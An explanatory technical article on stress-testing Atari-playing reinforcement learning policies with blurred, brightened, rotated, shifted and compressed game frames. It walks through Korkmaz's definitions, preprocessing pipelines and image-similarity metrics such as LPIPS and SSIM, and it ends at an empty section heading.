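# Blur, brightness and compression changes to game frames as stress tests for reinforcement learning policies

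## What the test changes and what it leaves alone

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes a situation, acts, receives a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in the long run. Its policy is the rule it learns for choosing an action based on what it observes. Since 2013, researchers have trained policies to play video games from the screen image alone, most often Atari 2600 games.

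A policy that scores well on the ordinary screen may still depend on features of the image that have nothing to do with the game. A tester can check for this by slightly blurring, brightening, rotating or compressing the frames the policy receives as it plays, then comparing its score with the usual one. The tester chooses the change without looking at the policy's internal workings. Ezgi Korkmaz has done much of the work on this test. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) blurred the frames of Pong by replacing each pixel with the median of its 3-by-3 neighbourhood. A policy with ordinary training then scored −21, meaning it lost every point.

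### How a deep Q-network plays from pixels

Most of these experiments test deep Q-networks (DQNs) or close descendants of them. The first DQN, introduced in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), received only the picture, the score changes, a signal that the game had ended and the list of possible actions. It had no access to the memory of the emulator that runs the game.

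The emulator produces 60 frames a second, each 210 by 160 pixels in up to 128 colours. Mnih and colleagues turned each frame to greyscale, shrank it to 110 by 84 pixels and cropped it to an 84-by-84 square that roughly covers the playing area. They needed the crop only because their graphics code expected square images. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a recent version of the pipeline, which computes each grey value as 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue and then resizes the whole frame directly to 84 by 84. Each pixel of the result covers two and a half rows and almost two columns of the original screen, so a game object can become tiny. For the game Venture, the same pipeline adds a step to preserve the dot that represents the player, which ordinary resizing would smooth away.

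A single frame does not show which way a ball is moving, so the pipeline stacks the last four processed frames. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the network can infer movement from these frames. Applying the same blur or rotation to all four largely preserves this information.

The network passes the stack of frames through layers of filters that respond to local patterns, then outputs one number for each available action. The games tested in 2013 had between 4 and 18 actions. Each output is an action value, written Q(s, a). It estimates the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less, if the agent takes action a in situation s and plays as well as possible from then on. In Korkmaz's tests, the agent always takes the action with the highest value.

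A faint change to the image can have no effect or a large one because the policy picks the action with the highest value. If the change raises all the action values by the same amount, the choice stays the same. But if the top two actions are nearly tied, a tiny shift can reverse their order, and the paddle moves down instead of up.

### The game goes on as before

The test changes the frames the agent sees but leaves the game itself unchanged. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual formal description. The game is in a true state s, and the agent chooses its action from an altered version, ν(s). The game then moves on from s under its normal rules and gives its normal reward. Other tests change the environment's physics, such as the mass of an object, while the agent sees everything correctly.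 A drop in score on those tests may only mean that the task has become harder. With altered frames the task stays the same, so a drop comes from how the policy responds to the image, provided that the image still contains what a player needs to know.

The course of play does change. A wrong action leads to a state that the agent would not otherwise have reached, and it must act there too on an altered picture. Zhang and colleagues put an upper limit on the damage. Let D be the largest amount by which an allowed image change can shift the policy's action probabilities in any state. The loss in expected discounted reward is then at most

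α × D, where α = 2 × [1 + γ/(1−γ)²] × (largest possible reward in one step).

Here γ is the discount factor, the weight on a reward one step later. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, and rewards no larger than 1, α is about 19,800. Total discounted reward lies between −100 and 100, so two totals can differ by at most 200, and the formula is informative only when D is below about 0.01. For an agent that always takes the top-valued action, D is either 0 or 1. If the choice changes in even one state, the limit is useless, and the tester has to run the agent in the game to measure the effect.

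Experiments suggest that the damage depends heavily on which actions flip. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that repaints frames with an image generator. When the attack was used on only a quarter of the steps, a standard DQN's usual Pong score fell from the maximum of 21 to −20.8. The attack targeted steps where the gap between the best and worst action values was unusually wide, so attacking a random quarter would probably have lowered the score less. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a road, the same attack lowered the score from 34.1 to 19.6.

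Counting changed actions is a poor substitute for measuring the score over a full game. When a one-degree rotation was tested on a Freeway policy that cleans up its input before acting, it changed 26.9 percent of the actions, and the policy scored 27.2. Sun and colleagues' repainting changed fewer actions, 22.8 percent, but the policy scored only 21.8.

An unchanged score also doesn't prove much by itself. Zhang and colleagues describe a toy environment with three states in which an adversary reduces the best policy's reward to zero by showing it the wrong state each time. A policy that acts at random loses no reward, because it never uses the observation.

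### Korkmaz's two definitions

An adversarial perturbation is a small image change that an attacker computes from a particular network to make that network fail. The attacker typically calculates which pixels to change, and in which direction, to push the network most strongly towards a bad action, and often has to repeat the calculation for every frame. The result usually looks like faint noise.

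Korkmaz's first definition covers such attacks along with everything milder. It describes an image change as an amount added to the frame, ξ(s, π), which may depend on both the state s and the policy π. (For a blur, this amount is the blurred frame minus the original.) The function ξ is an (ε, δ)-high-sensitivity direction function for π if two conditions hold:

- perceptual distance between s and s + ξ(s, π) ≤ ε, for every state s;
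- expected return of π on the changed frames < δ × its expected return on the original frames.

A vision network computes perceptual distance, a measure of how different two images look. The number ε limits how visible the change can be, and δ is the largest share of its original return that the policy can keep. With δ = 0.1, a change qualifies only if it reduces the return by more than 90%.

The second condition makes sense only when the normal return is positive. With δ set to 0.5, a weak Pong policy with a return of −10 meets the condition without any image change, since −10 is less than −5. Korkmaz's experiments avoid this problem by measuring losses from the lowest possible score of each game. The test procedure matches the definition's visual condition only loosely, because the definition caps the distance in every state, while the procedure returns the average over a run.

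The second definition is for a fixed (ε, δ)-high-sensitivity direction function ξ(s), which may use the frame but no information about the policy. This standard is much harder to meet, because the same function must satisfy both conditions for every policy in a chosen set Π.

In Korkmaz's results for the game BankHeist, rotating the frames by 1.4 degrees removed at least 99 percent of the achievable score for a standard policy and for two policies trained with a defence against adversarial perturbations. The rotation therefore qualifies for that set of three, as long as ε is large enough to admit it. A median blur over 5-by-5 pixels removed 98 percent of the achievable score for the standard policy but only 0.3 percent for the policy with Zhang and colleagues' defence, so the blur does not qualify for any set that contains both policies, at any useful value of δ.

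If a tester tries ten rotation angles on one policy and reports the worst, calling the change "fixed" could be misleading, because the tester used the policy's scores to choose it, even without using the network's weights. Korkmaz sets the strength separately for each game, then uses the same settings for all the differently trained policies, so the comparison between them doesn't depend on settings tuned against the defended ones.

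### Two meanings of "semantic"

Papers on this subject often call an image change "semantic", but they use the word in two different senses. Korkmaz uses it for changes that a person can recognise and name, such as "brighter" or "rotated", unlike a pattern of pixel noise that can be described only by the calculation that produced it. The 2021 workshop paper *Adversarial Training Blocks Generalization in Neural Policies* refers to "semantically meaningful natural perturbations" and lists rotation, brightness, contrast and compression artifacts.

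Sun and colleagues call a change semantic when it alters what the frame depicts in a way that is relevant to the decision. They compare the altered frame with the valid states, meaning those the game can reach under some policy. The change is semantic if another valid state is as close to the altered frame as the true state is, or closer. In a driving simulator, their attack erases a pedestrian from a crosswalk, so the nearest valid state becomes one where the road is empty.

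Korkmaz counts a brightness change as semantic, but Sun and colleagues do not. Brightening a Pong screen doesn't change the ball's distance from either paddle, so the right move is the same. Sun and colleagues say the same about shifted frames, and support the point with a defence called DMBP, which uses a generative model and the recent history to reconstruct the clean frame. With blurred frames, a standard policy scored −21 in Pong without DMBP and 20 with it. With frames shifted by one pixel, the scores were −21 and 17.8. The information needed to play was evidently still available, though some of it may have come from earlier frames rather than the altered one. In Freeway, DMBP barely helped against the shift, raising the score from 26 to 27.2, compared with the normal 34.1.

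Whether a named change leaves the decision-relevant content intact depends on the game and the strength of the change, so a tester has to check the frames. Sun and colleagues do not compute the nearest valid state, which they consider too computationally demanding, so their verdict on Korkmaz's changes is a judgement rather than a measurement. Even a change that sounds harmless can remove something important. A 3-by-3 median blur replaces each pixel with the middle value of nine, so it erases a bright object of fewer than five pixels on a dark background, which in an 84-by-84 frame could be the ball. A low score under such a blur may show only that the policy cannot play without seeing the ball, which no player could do.

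### Where the idea came from

Computer vision had tests of this kind several years before reinforcement learning did. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018) introduced ImageNet-C, a corrupted copy of the validation photographs from the ImageNet object-recognition challenge. It contains 15 types of corruption, including blur, fog, brightness, contrast and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. The revised paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), stated the distinction that the approach depends on. Corruption robustness is a classifier's average accuracy over a family of changes chosen without reference to the classifier, whereas adversarial robustness is its accuracy under the worst small change that can be tailored to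 it.

The 2019 paper also added ImageNet-P, which contains short sequences in which a photograph gradually slides, rotates, tilts or brightens. It measures how often the classifier's prediction changes during a sequence. Together, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P include changes similar to nearly all those Korkmaz later applied to Atari games. Neither of Korkmaz's two papers cites ImageNet-C. Both start from the literature on adversarial examples, so the two fields may well have arrived at the same idea independently.

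Korkmaz presented the workshop paper at a NeurIPS 2021 workshop on distribution shifts, which are differences between training data and later inputs. It compared standard policies with policies trained by Zhang and colleagues' method, which is intended to harden them. In results averaged over ten episodes, the policies trained by that method were more sensitive to the named changes. The full version, which the AAAI conference published in June 2023, added the two definitions and the measurements of perceptual distance, and compared the changes with a worst-case attack in five games. It also expanded the set of changes to six: brightness and contrast together, compression artifacts, rotation, shifting, perspective transformation and median blur.

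## Building the image changes

Each of Korkmaz's six changes is a standard image operation that takes a few lines of code. Two testers can still get quite different frames from the same description, because the result depends on details such as the image size when they apply the change. This is easy to see in Pong, whose screen shows little more than two paddles, two walls, the score and a ball.

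JAXAtari, an open-source re-implementation of Atari games, lists Pong's sizes and colours in its code. The original cartridge may differ slightly. On a screen 160 pixels wide and 210 high, the ball is 2 pixels wide and 4 high, and each paddle is 4 wide and 16 high. The greyscale formula described earlier turns the brown background into 87 on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The player's paddle becomes 147, the opponent's 148, and the ball and walls 236, so the ball is 149 grey levels brighter than the background. After resizing to 84 by 84, the ball is about 1 pixel wide and 1.6 high.

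### Brightness and contrast

Korkmaz changes brightness and contrast together with one linear rule:

new pixel = α × old pixel + β

The factor α changes contrast by scaling the differences between pixels, and the offset β changes brightness by adding the same amount to every pixel. An ordinary greyscale pixel can hold only whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the program then has to round the result and clip it, setting values above 255 to 255 and values below 0 to 0. OpenCV, a widely used image-processing library, has a function for rounding and clipping, which its tutorial on brightness and contrast applies to every pixel.

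For Pong, Korkmaz set α to 1.7 and β to 40. On JAXAtari's colours the arithmetic runs as follows:

| Object | Grey value | 1.7 × value + 40 | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 87 | 188 | 188 |
| Player's paddle | 147 | 290 | 255 |
| Opponent's paddle | 148 | 292 | 255 |
| Ball and walls | 236 | 441 | 255 |

The ball is now 67 levels brighter than the background instead of 149, and the paddles are 67 levels brighter instead of about 60. The ball and paddles are now the same white, so they merge into one shape when they touch. Everything a player needs is still on the screen, but the change alters contrast as well as brightness.

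Clipping is easy to get wrong. Some numerical code wraps values around instead of clipping them, so 256 becomes 0 and 257 becomes 1. The ball's 441 would become 185, three levels from the background's 188, and the ball would almost disappear. A score of −21 with that code would result from a programming error.

The result also depends on when the program clips pixel values to the range 0 to 255. For the shooting game Riverraid, Korkmaz used α = 2.4 and β = −275. If the program clips only once, at the end, pixels of 114 or less turn black, pixels of 221 or more turn white, and the values in between spread across the full scale. If it also clips after the multiplication, the entire frame turns black, because no pixel can then exceed 255 and adding −275 makes every value negative.

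A tester also has to state the pixel scale, because many programs divide pixel values by 255 before the network receives them. An offset of −275 makes sense only on the 0-to-255 scale. In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) added random noise to Pong frames to test whether an agent can notice unfamiliar input. The noise had a standard deviation between 0.08 and 0.38, which makes sense only on a 0-to-1 scale and equals about 20 to 97 grey levels on the 0-to-255 scale.

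### Median blur

A median blur replaces each pixel's value with the middle value from a square window around it. The setting k is the window's width in pixels. OpenCV's *Image Filtering* specifies that k must be an odd number greater than 1. With k = 5, the program sorts 25 values and takes the 13th.

An averaging blur spreads a bright dot into a larger, dimmer one. A median blur deletes the dot if it fills less than half of the window. Intel, whose image-processing library includes the same filter, says it removes "isolated intensity spikes", a description that fits a Pong ball on a plain background.

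At the game's native resolution, the ball is 2 pixels wide and 4 pixels tall. A 3-by-3 median filter keeps a ball pixel bright only if the ball fills at least five of the nine pixels in the window around it. The ball fills six in the two middle rows but only four in the top and bottom rows, so the filter leaves a 2-by-2 square. A 5-by-5 median filter removes the ball entirely, because it needs 13 bright pixels in the window and the ball has only eight. The paddle loses only 4 of its 64 pixels to the 3-by-3 filter and 12 to the 5-by-5 filter.

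Even the smaller window can remove the ball if the blur is applied after resizing. By default, OpenCV resizes by linear interpolation, which computes each new pixel from the nearest two rows and two columns of the old image. The ball's brightness then reaches at most two rows and two columns of the 84-by-84 frame, wherever the ball falls on the new grid. That is at most four pixels, and a 3-by-3 median needs five bright pixels to keep the ball. The blur therefore erases the ball whenever it is not right beside a paddle or a wall.

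Other resizing methods leave slightly more of the ball after the blur. With area averaging, where each new pixel is the average of the area it covers, the ball touches three rows in two out of five vertical alignments, and the blur leaves a smudge at most 21 levels brighter than the background. The 2013 pipeline of Mnih and colleagues shrank height and width by the same factor of about 1.9, which leaves a taller ball. With area averaging, that pipeline could leave a smudge up to 43 levels brighter than the background.

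Korkmaz used the 3-by-3 window in Pong but does not say whether the blur came before or after resizing. If it came before, half of the ball remained when the program shrank the frame, and the score of −21 is evidence that the policy is fragile. If it came after, the policy may have been playing without a visible ball.

Even with the ball deleted from the frame, an observer can estimate its height from the opponent's paddle alone, because in JAXAtari's code the paddle moves towards the ball's height on seven steps out of eight. This may partly explain why the DMBP defence brought the score back to 20 on blurred Pong frames in the tests by Sun and colleagues, but a weaker blur would explain it equally well. Their results table gives the rotation angle and the shift size, but not the blur's window size.

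A tester can check whether blur erases the ball in a particular setup by saving a few hundred blurred frames and counting how many still have a pixel at the ball's position that differs from the background. If few do, the blur has removed information the policy needs to choose its actions.

### Compression artifacts

Image formats such as JPEG save space by storing fine detail less precisely. This can cause ringing, a faint ripple around sharp edges, and blocking, where the picture breaks into visible squares. Korkmaz includes these effects as discrete cosine transform (DCT) artifacts, named after the calculation that causes them. Their strength is set by a "level of artifacts", κ. The conference paper does not give a formula for κ, a block size or the name of a compression program. The usual method, which JPEG follows, works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels.

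The DCT rewrites a block as a weighted sum of 64 fixed patterns. The first pattern is flat, and the others are ripples that run across the block, down it or both ways, from very broad to very fine. The weight of each pattern is its coefficient:

F(u, v) = ¼ × C(u) × C(v) × Σ f(x, y) × cos[(2x + 1)uπ/16] × cos[(2y + 1)vπ/16]

Here f(x, y) is the value of the pixel in column x and row y, and the sum runs over all 64 pixels. x, y, u and v each range from 0 to 7. C(0) is 1/√2, and C is 1 otherwise. A larger u means finer ripples across the block, and a larger v means finer ripples down it.

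To compress the image, the program then divides each coefficient by a number called the quantisation step and rounds the result to a whole number. To show the picture again, it multiplies the whole numbers by the same step and adds up the 64 patterns, using the results as weights. Only the rounding loses information. A coefficient smaller than half the step rounds to zero, and its pattern disappears from the block.

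Compression damages small objects most. Suppose a block of Pong background at 87 contains one pixel at 236. The extra brightness of 149 contributes to each of the 64 coefficients in proportion to the value of that coefficient's pattern at the pixel. No pattern has a value above 0.2405, so no coefficient receives more than 149 × 0.2405, or about 36. The transform also preserves the sum of squares, so the squares of the 64 contributions add up to 149², and their typical size is 149/8, or about 19. A block split down the middle between background and wall has one coefficient of 540, so rounding coarse enough to remove the dot barely affects the edge of the wall.

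With the same quantisation step for all coefficients, the block with the single bright pixel comes out like this:

| Quantisation step | Ripple patterns left | Bright pixel | Pixel to its right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 63 | 236 | 87 |
| 40 | 23 | 253 | 81 |
| 60 | 6 | 169 | 64 |
| 80 | 0 | 90 | 90 |

With a step of 60, the largest coefficient, 35.8, becomes 0.597 after division, rounds to 1 and returns as 60. A coefficient of 28.6 becomes 0.477 and rounds to zero. Six ripples remain, each stronger than before. They no longer cancel out fully away from the bright pixel, so its neighbour drops from 87 to 64, an effect called ringing. With a step of 80, every ripple rounds to zero and the block becomes a uniform 90, with no dot. Any step of 72 or more also removes the dot.

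Compression can also brighten a small object, as it does with a step of 40. Many of the coefficients lie between 20 and 36, and rounding raises them all to 40, so the pixel ends up brighter than it began. The same step produces blocking. An empty background block has a flat coefficient of 696. Dividing by 40 gives 17.4, which rounds to 17 and decodes to a grey value of 85. The block with the bright pixel has a flat coefficient of 715, which rounds to 18 steps and decodes to 90. That block becomes a faint square, five levels brighter than the empty blocks around it.

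JPEG uses a separate step for each pattern, small for broad patterns and large for fine ones. The JPEG standard's example table for brightness has steps from 10 to 121, which lower the same pixel from 236 to about 176. Doubling every step lowers it to about 110, and the rest of its brightness is lost or spread thinly over the block.

The effect of compression, like that of blur, depends heavily on frame size. A native ball of 2 by 4 pixels, centred in its block, has a ripple coefficient of about 195, so a uniform step would have to exceed 390 to remove it. That is more than five times the step that removes a single pixel. In an 84 by 84 frame, the ball covers the equivalent of fewer than two full pixels, and compression that looks moderate can erase it. Each 8-pixel block also covers more of the game, spanning nearly a tenth of the resized frame's width compared with a twentieth of the native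 width.

### Rotation, shift and perspective

The last three changes move the contents of the frame. For each pixel of the new image, the program calculates the corresponding position in the old image and copies the value from there.

Rotation turns the frame about its centre by an angle θ. With x and y measured from the centre, the new pixel at (x, y) takes its value from the old position

(x cos θ + y sin θ, −x sin θ + y cos θ).

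Rotating an 84-by-84 frame by 3 degrees about its centre moves the corners by about 3.1 pixels and the middle of each side by about 2.2, while the centre stays still. The player's paddle in Pong sits about 33 pixels from the centre, so it moves up or down by 1.7 pixels, or 4.3 rows of the native screen. When the ball is in mid-court, the paddle therefore appears out of line with it by about a quarter of the paddle's height. By the time the ball reaches the paddle, both have moved by nearly the same amount, so the frame still contains the information needed for the final adjustment.

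Most pixels in the rotated frame map to positions between pixels in the original, so the program has to interpolate. Linear interpolation takes a weighted average of the four nearest pixels. If a new pixel falls midway between one ball pixel and three background pixels, its value is 124, compared with 236 for the ball. Rotation therefore also softens the image slightly, especially one-pixel objects.

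A shift by whole pixels avoids this. The new pixel at (x, y) takes the old value at (x − tx, y − ty), where tx and ty are whole numbers, so the grey values themselves don't change. The distances between objects also stay the same, except for anything that slides off the edge, but the objects' positions in the frame change. In JAXAtari's Pong, the paddles move only up and down, so even a one-pixel sideways shift puts both of them in positions that never occur in the ordinary frames used to train a policy.

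A perspective transform tilts the picture, as if the player were looking at the screen from an angle. It uses a 3-by-3 matrix Γ:

new(i, j) = old((Γ11 i + Γ12 j + Γ13)/D, (Γ21 i + Γ22 j + Γ23)/D), with D = Γ31 i + Γ32 j + Γ33

When D is 1 everywhere, the formula can only shift, rotate, stretch or slant the frame. A D that varies with position shrinks one part of the picture relative to another. Straight lines stay straight in both cases. OpenCV computes the matrix from four points in the old image and their target positions in the new one.

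Korkmaz measures the strength of the change by a norm, the largest distance that any corner of the frame moves. Suppose the tester pulls the two top corners of an 84-by-84 frame inwards by 3 pixels each and leaves the bottom corners alone, giving a norm of 3. The top edge shrinks from 83 pixels to 77, measured between the corner pixels, and the point that was at the centre rises by 1.6 pixels. The upper half of the game is now about 40 pixels high and the lower half about 43, so a ball climbing at constant speed in the game would appear to slow down.

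The norm does not determine the transform, which depends on eight numbers (two coordinates for each of four corners), because it gives only the size of one movement. A 3-pixel sideways shift also has a norm of 3, and a rotation of 3 degrees has a norm of about 3.1. Repeating a perspective test requires the new positions of all four corners, but Korkmaz reports only the norm.

As printed, Korkmaz's equations also use the same matrix Γ both to map source points to their destinations and to find where each new pixel came from. As usually defined, these mappings run in opposite directions, so the program must invert the matrix for one of them. Without that inversion, corners that should move inwards move outwards, and the picture loses content at its edges, where the intended change would leave gaps.

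### What goes into the gaps

Rotating, shifting or tilting a frame leaves areas near its edges with no original pixels to fill them. OpenCV fills these areas with black by default, though the programmer can choose another constant value. Repeating the nearest edge pixel is a common alternative.

Shifting a frame leaves gaps at its edges, and filling them can change the image more than the shift does. Moving an 84-by-84 frame two pixels sideways and one pixel down leaves 250 pixels to fill, about 3.5 percent of the image. If they are black, they form a band along two sides of the screen that is 87 levels darker than Pong's background. Pong's ball, by comparison, covers about four pixels. A policy that fails on such frames may be reacting to the band, and the tester can check by repeating the run with the gaps filled by copied edge pixels. Korkmaz does not say how the gaps were filled.

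Median blur has a smaller version of the same problem, because windows at the edge extend beyond the image. OpenCV repeats the edge pixels, while Kornia, an image-processing library for neural networks, pads with zeros. With zero padding, five of the nine values in a 3-by-3 window centered on a corner pixel are zero, so the median is zero and the pixel turns black. A 5-by-5 window turns three pixels black in each corner. This will rarely matter in Pong, but OpenCV and Kornia produce different frames with the same "median blur, k = 5" setting.

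### Where the change enters the pipeline

The tester has to choose whether to change the native screen or the processed frame that the network receives. The Farama Foundation, which documents the standard interface to the Atari games, lists native frames in colour and in greyscale, so the tester can apply a change in at least three places: the colour screen, the grey screen or the resized frame.

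A brightness change has different effects on the grey and colour screens. On the grey screen, Korkmaz's Pong setting raises both paddles and the ball to 255. On the colour screen, it clips red, green and blue separately. After conversion to grey, the player's paddle is at 231, the opponent's at 245 and the ball at 255, so the ball remains distinguishable from the paddles.

Because of clipping, the order of resizing and brightening also matters. For example, a pixel in the small frame may be half ball and half background. If the tester brightens first, the ball becomes 255 and the background 188, and resizing averages them to about 222. If the tester resizes first, the pixel starts at about 162, which the brightening rule raises to 315 and clips to 255. Resizing first therefore turns the soft edge of the ball fully white and makes the ball look larger.

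Rotating a frame before resizing gives a different result from rotating it afterward, because the pipeline shrinks height more than width. Turning the small frame by 3 degrees moves the player's paddle by the equivalent of 4.3 native rows, whereas turning the native screen by the same angle moves it by only 3.2. Order also matters for shifts. One pixel on the native screen is about half a pixel after resizing, so a one-pixel shift made before resizing alters the shading of edges and may not move anything by a whole pixel.

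The difference between changing the native screen and changing the resized frame is greatest for pixelation, one of the corruptions that Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro applied to Pong. Their program shrinks the image by a factor f and enlarges it again. With f = 0.6, their mildest setting, the native screen shrinks to 96 by 126 pixels. That is still more detail than an 84-by-84 frame can hold, so the agent would lose little beyond what ordinary resizing removes. The same setting shrinks the 84-by-84 frame to about 50 by 50 pixels.

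Hendrycks and Dietterich found a related problem with image classifiers. Their results from corrupting 32 by 32 pixel images did not predict robustness on larger images. Changes made at native resolution and changes made to the small frame are best treated as two different tests.

If the pipeline crops the frame, a shift or rotation made before cropping may have its black band cut off, while real content from outside the crop moves into view. Sun and colleagues convert frames to greyscale, reduce them to 84 by 84 and crop them with an offset that depends on the game, 10 for Pong and 0 for Freeway. They describe rotations and shifts as changes to the agent's state, which is an 84-by-84 grey image, and this suggests that the changes come after preprocessing. Korkmaz's formulas also operate on the state, which suggests the same order, but the conference paper contains no description of the preprocessing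 that would confirm it.

### Fixed or random, one frame or four

Korkmaz uses one setting for all frames of a game. The change to a frame then depends only on that frame, as the definition of a fixed direction function requires, and another tester can reproduce it exactly. Other benchmarks randomize their changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich vary many of their corruptions between images even at the same severity, so the fog, for example, differs from image to image. The motion blur in Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro's benchmark smears the image at a random angle of up to 45 degrees in either direction.

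Random settings protect against a result that holds for only one angle. They also add variation between runs, so the tester has to record the range of values, the random seed and whether the program draws a new value once per game, step or frame.

Drawing a new value for every frame causes problems for agents that receive a stack of four frames. Random angles or shifts distort the information about speed and direction, even if a person could play from each frame on its own. Suppose the ball moves two pixels to the right between two frames, and the program shifts the second frame two pixels to the left. The ball appears to stand still while the paddles and walls jump sideways.

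If the setting changes from step to step, the tester must store the original frames and apply the current setting to all four frames in the stack at each step. Changing each frame only once, as it arrives, would mix old and new settings in the stack. Korkmaz's fixed settings avoid this problem, although the conference paper does not say whether the policies received stacked frames. Sun and colleagues did not stack frames, so the policies they tested could not read the ball's direction from a single input.

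## Deciding how strong a change may be

Any policy fails if the frames are dark or blurred enough, so a tester has to limit the strength of the change. Research on adversarial perturbations usually does this with an lp ball, the set of all images whose pixel values are within a fixed distance of the original's. The most common version, l-infinity, lets no pixel change by more than ε. Sun and colleagues ran attacks with ε = 1/255 and ε = 15/255, or 1 and 15 grey levels.

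This limit does not suit changes such as brightening or shifting the image. Adding 20 to every pixel exceeds the smaller budget twentyfold, yet a person would keep playing as if someone had turned up the screen's brightness. A shift can exceed the budget by even more. Moving the whole image one pixel sideways, only 1/84 of its width, can lower a pixel that Pong's ball leaves by 149 levels.

Measuring the total change instead of the largest one doesn't help. The Euclidean (l2) distance squares every pixel's change, adds the squares and takes the square root. Adding 20 to all 7,056 pixels of an 84-by-84 frame gives a distance of 1,680. Erasing the ball gives about 200, because the ball covers so few pixels. A limit high enough to allow the harmless brightening would also allow erasing the ball.

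A change inside an lp ball can still be easy to see. Sun and colleagues found noise with a budget of 15/255 "easily recognizable" in frames from a driving simulator.

### How LPIPS measures distance

Korkmaz measures the changes with LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, built it from networks that had learned to recognise objects in photographs. The calculation has four steps:

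1. Feed both images into the network and record the output of several layers. Each layer gives a grid of locations, with one number per filter at each location.
2. At each location, scale the list of numbers to length 1.
3. Subtract one image's list from the other's, multiply each difference by a fixed weight for that filter, square the results and add them up.
4. Average over the locations in each layer, then add the layers together.

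As a formula:

d(x, x₀) = Σ over layers l of [1/(H_l W_l)] × Σ over locations of ‖w_l ⊙ (ŷ − ŷ₀)‖²

H_l and W_l are the height and width of the layer's grid, ŷ and ŷ₀ are the scaled lists for the two images, w_l holds the weights, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry.

Suppose a layer has two filters, each with a weight of 1. At one location they output (3, 4) for the original frame and (4, 3) for the altered one. Scaling each pair to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and the squared differences add up to 0.08. If the altered frame had given (6, 8), the scaled pairs would match and the distance would be zero. The calculation compares the mix of filter responses at each location and ignores their overall strength.

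To set the weights, Zhang, Isola and colleagues showed people a 64-by-64 colour patch from a photograph with two distorted copies, and asked which copy was closer to the original. The distortions included brightness, contrast, blur, shifts, warping and JPEG compression. Across six test sets, people agreed with one another 73.9 percent of the time, while guessing would give 50 percent. Before any weights were fitted, distances from three recognition networks agreed with people 67.0 to 68.9 percent of the time, a modest improvement on the 63.2 percent for Euclidean distance.

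Because of the averaging in the fourth step, a change that erases a small object may barely raise the total, even if that object is the most important one on the screen. AlexNet, one of the three networks, divides an 84-by-84 frame into 400 locations in its first layer, and a Pong ball in open court affects about nine of them. Each location in a deeper layer covers more of the frame, so the ball affects a larger share of the locations there, but its effect is mixed with that of its surroundings.

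### SSIM and reconstruction error

The structural similarity index, SSIM, is an older measure that needs no trained network. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, compare small windows of the two images in three ways and multiply the results:

- luminance: (2μₓμᵧ + C₁) / (μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)
- contrast: (2σₓσᵧ + C₂) / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)
- structure: (σₓᵧ + C₂/2) / (σₓσᵧ + C₂/2)

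Here μ is a window's mean grey value, σ its standard deviation and σₓᵧ the covariance between the two windows. The constants C₁ and C₂ prevent division by zero and are usually 6.5 and 58.5 on the 0-to-255 scale. The score is the average over all windows, and only identical images score exactly 1. The common SSIM programs compared in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (2021) make different design choices, so a tester should record which program produced a score.

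Wang and colleagues wanted to measure whether the structure of a picture survives a change, which is close to what a game tester needs to know. They altered a photograph of a boat in several ways, each with the same mean squared pixel error. On their measure, brightening scored 0.990, stretching the contrast 0.917, blur 0.705 and JPEG compression 0.695. A viewer can easily see the stretched contrast, but a simple formula almost completely reverses it, whereas blur and compression permanently destroy detail.

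On flat game screens, however, SSIM can give very misleading scores. In a window of uniform grey, only the luminance term can differ from 1. Adding 20 to Pong's background of 87 gives a sensible 0.98, but adding 20 to a black background gives 6.5/406.5, or 0.016, which would suggest that the two pictures had almost nothing in common. *Understanding SSIM* (2020) reports similar results for single-grey images and concludes that the luminance term does not match people's ability to see differences in brightness. SSIM also averages over the frame, so with the usual 11-by-11 window, erasing the ball from open court leaves Pong's score above 0.97, about what adding 20 to every pixel gives.

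Reconstruction error measures whether an altered frame looks like the game at all. Sun and colleagues train an autoencoder, a network that compresses a frame and then rebuilds it, on unaltered frames from one game. The error is the Euclidean distance between a frame and its rebuilt version, and it tends to be large for frames unlike those in training. Because this measure does not compare the altered frame with the true one, a realistic frame with the ball in the wrong place can have a low error.

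Sun and colleagues applied all three measures to Korkmaz's changes in Freeway. The table also lists the scores of a standard DQN, which normally reaches 34.1, and the scores with DMBP, the defence that reconstructs the clean frame.

| Change in Freeway | SSIM | LPIPS | Reconstruction error | DQN score | With DMBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.943 | 0.046 | 15.30 | 23 | 27.2 |
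| Median blur | 0.597 | 0.354 | 5.81 | 18 | 33.2 |
| Rotation by 1 degree | 0.824 | 0.035 | 6.41 | 26.6 | 27.6 |
| Shift by 1 pixel | 0.605 | 0.074 | 9.32 | 26 | 27.2 |

How the changes rank by strength depends on the metric. A stronger change lowers SSIM and raises LPIPS and reconstruction error. Blur is the strongest change by SSIM and LPIPS but the mildest by reconstruction error. Brightness is the mildest by SSIM but by far the strongest by reconstruction error. The measurements come from one randomly chosen episode per change, but the gaps are too wide for that to explain the different rankings.

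None of the three measures reliably shows how much useful information is left in a frame. Blur has ten times the LPIPS of the rotation, yet DMBP restored almost the full score on blurred frames and added only one point on rotated ones. DMBP was trained on unaltered frames, so it may be better at correcting blur than rotation. Even so, its result on blur shows that the blurred frames and the recent history together still held nearly all the information the policy needed.

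### The strengths Korkmaz used

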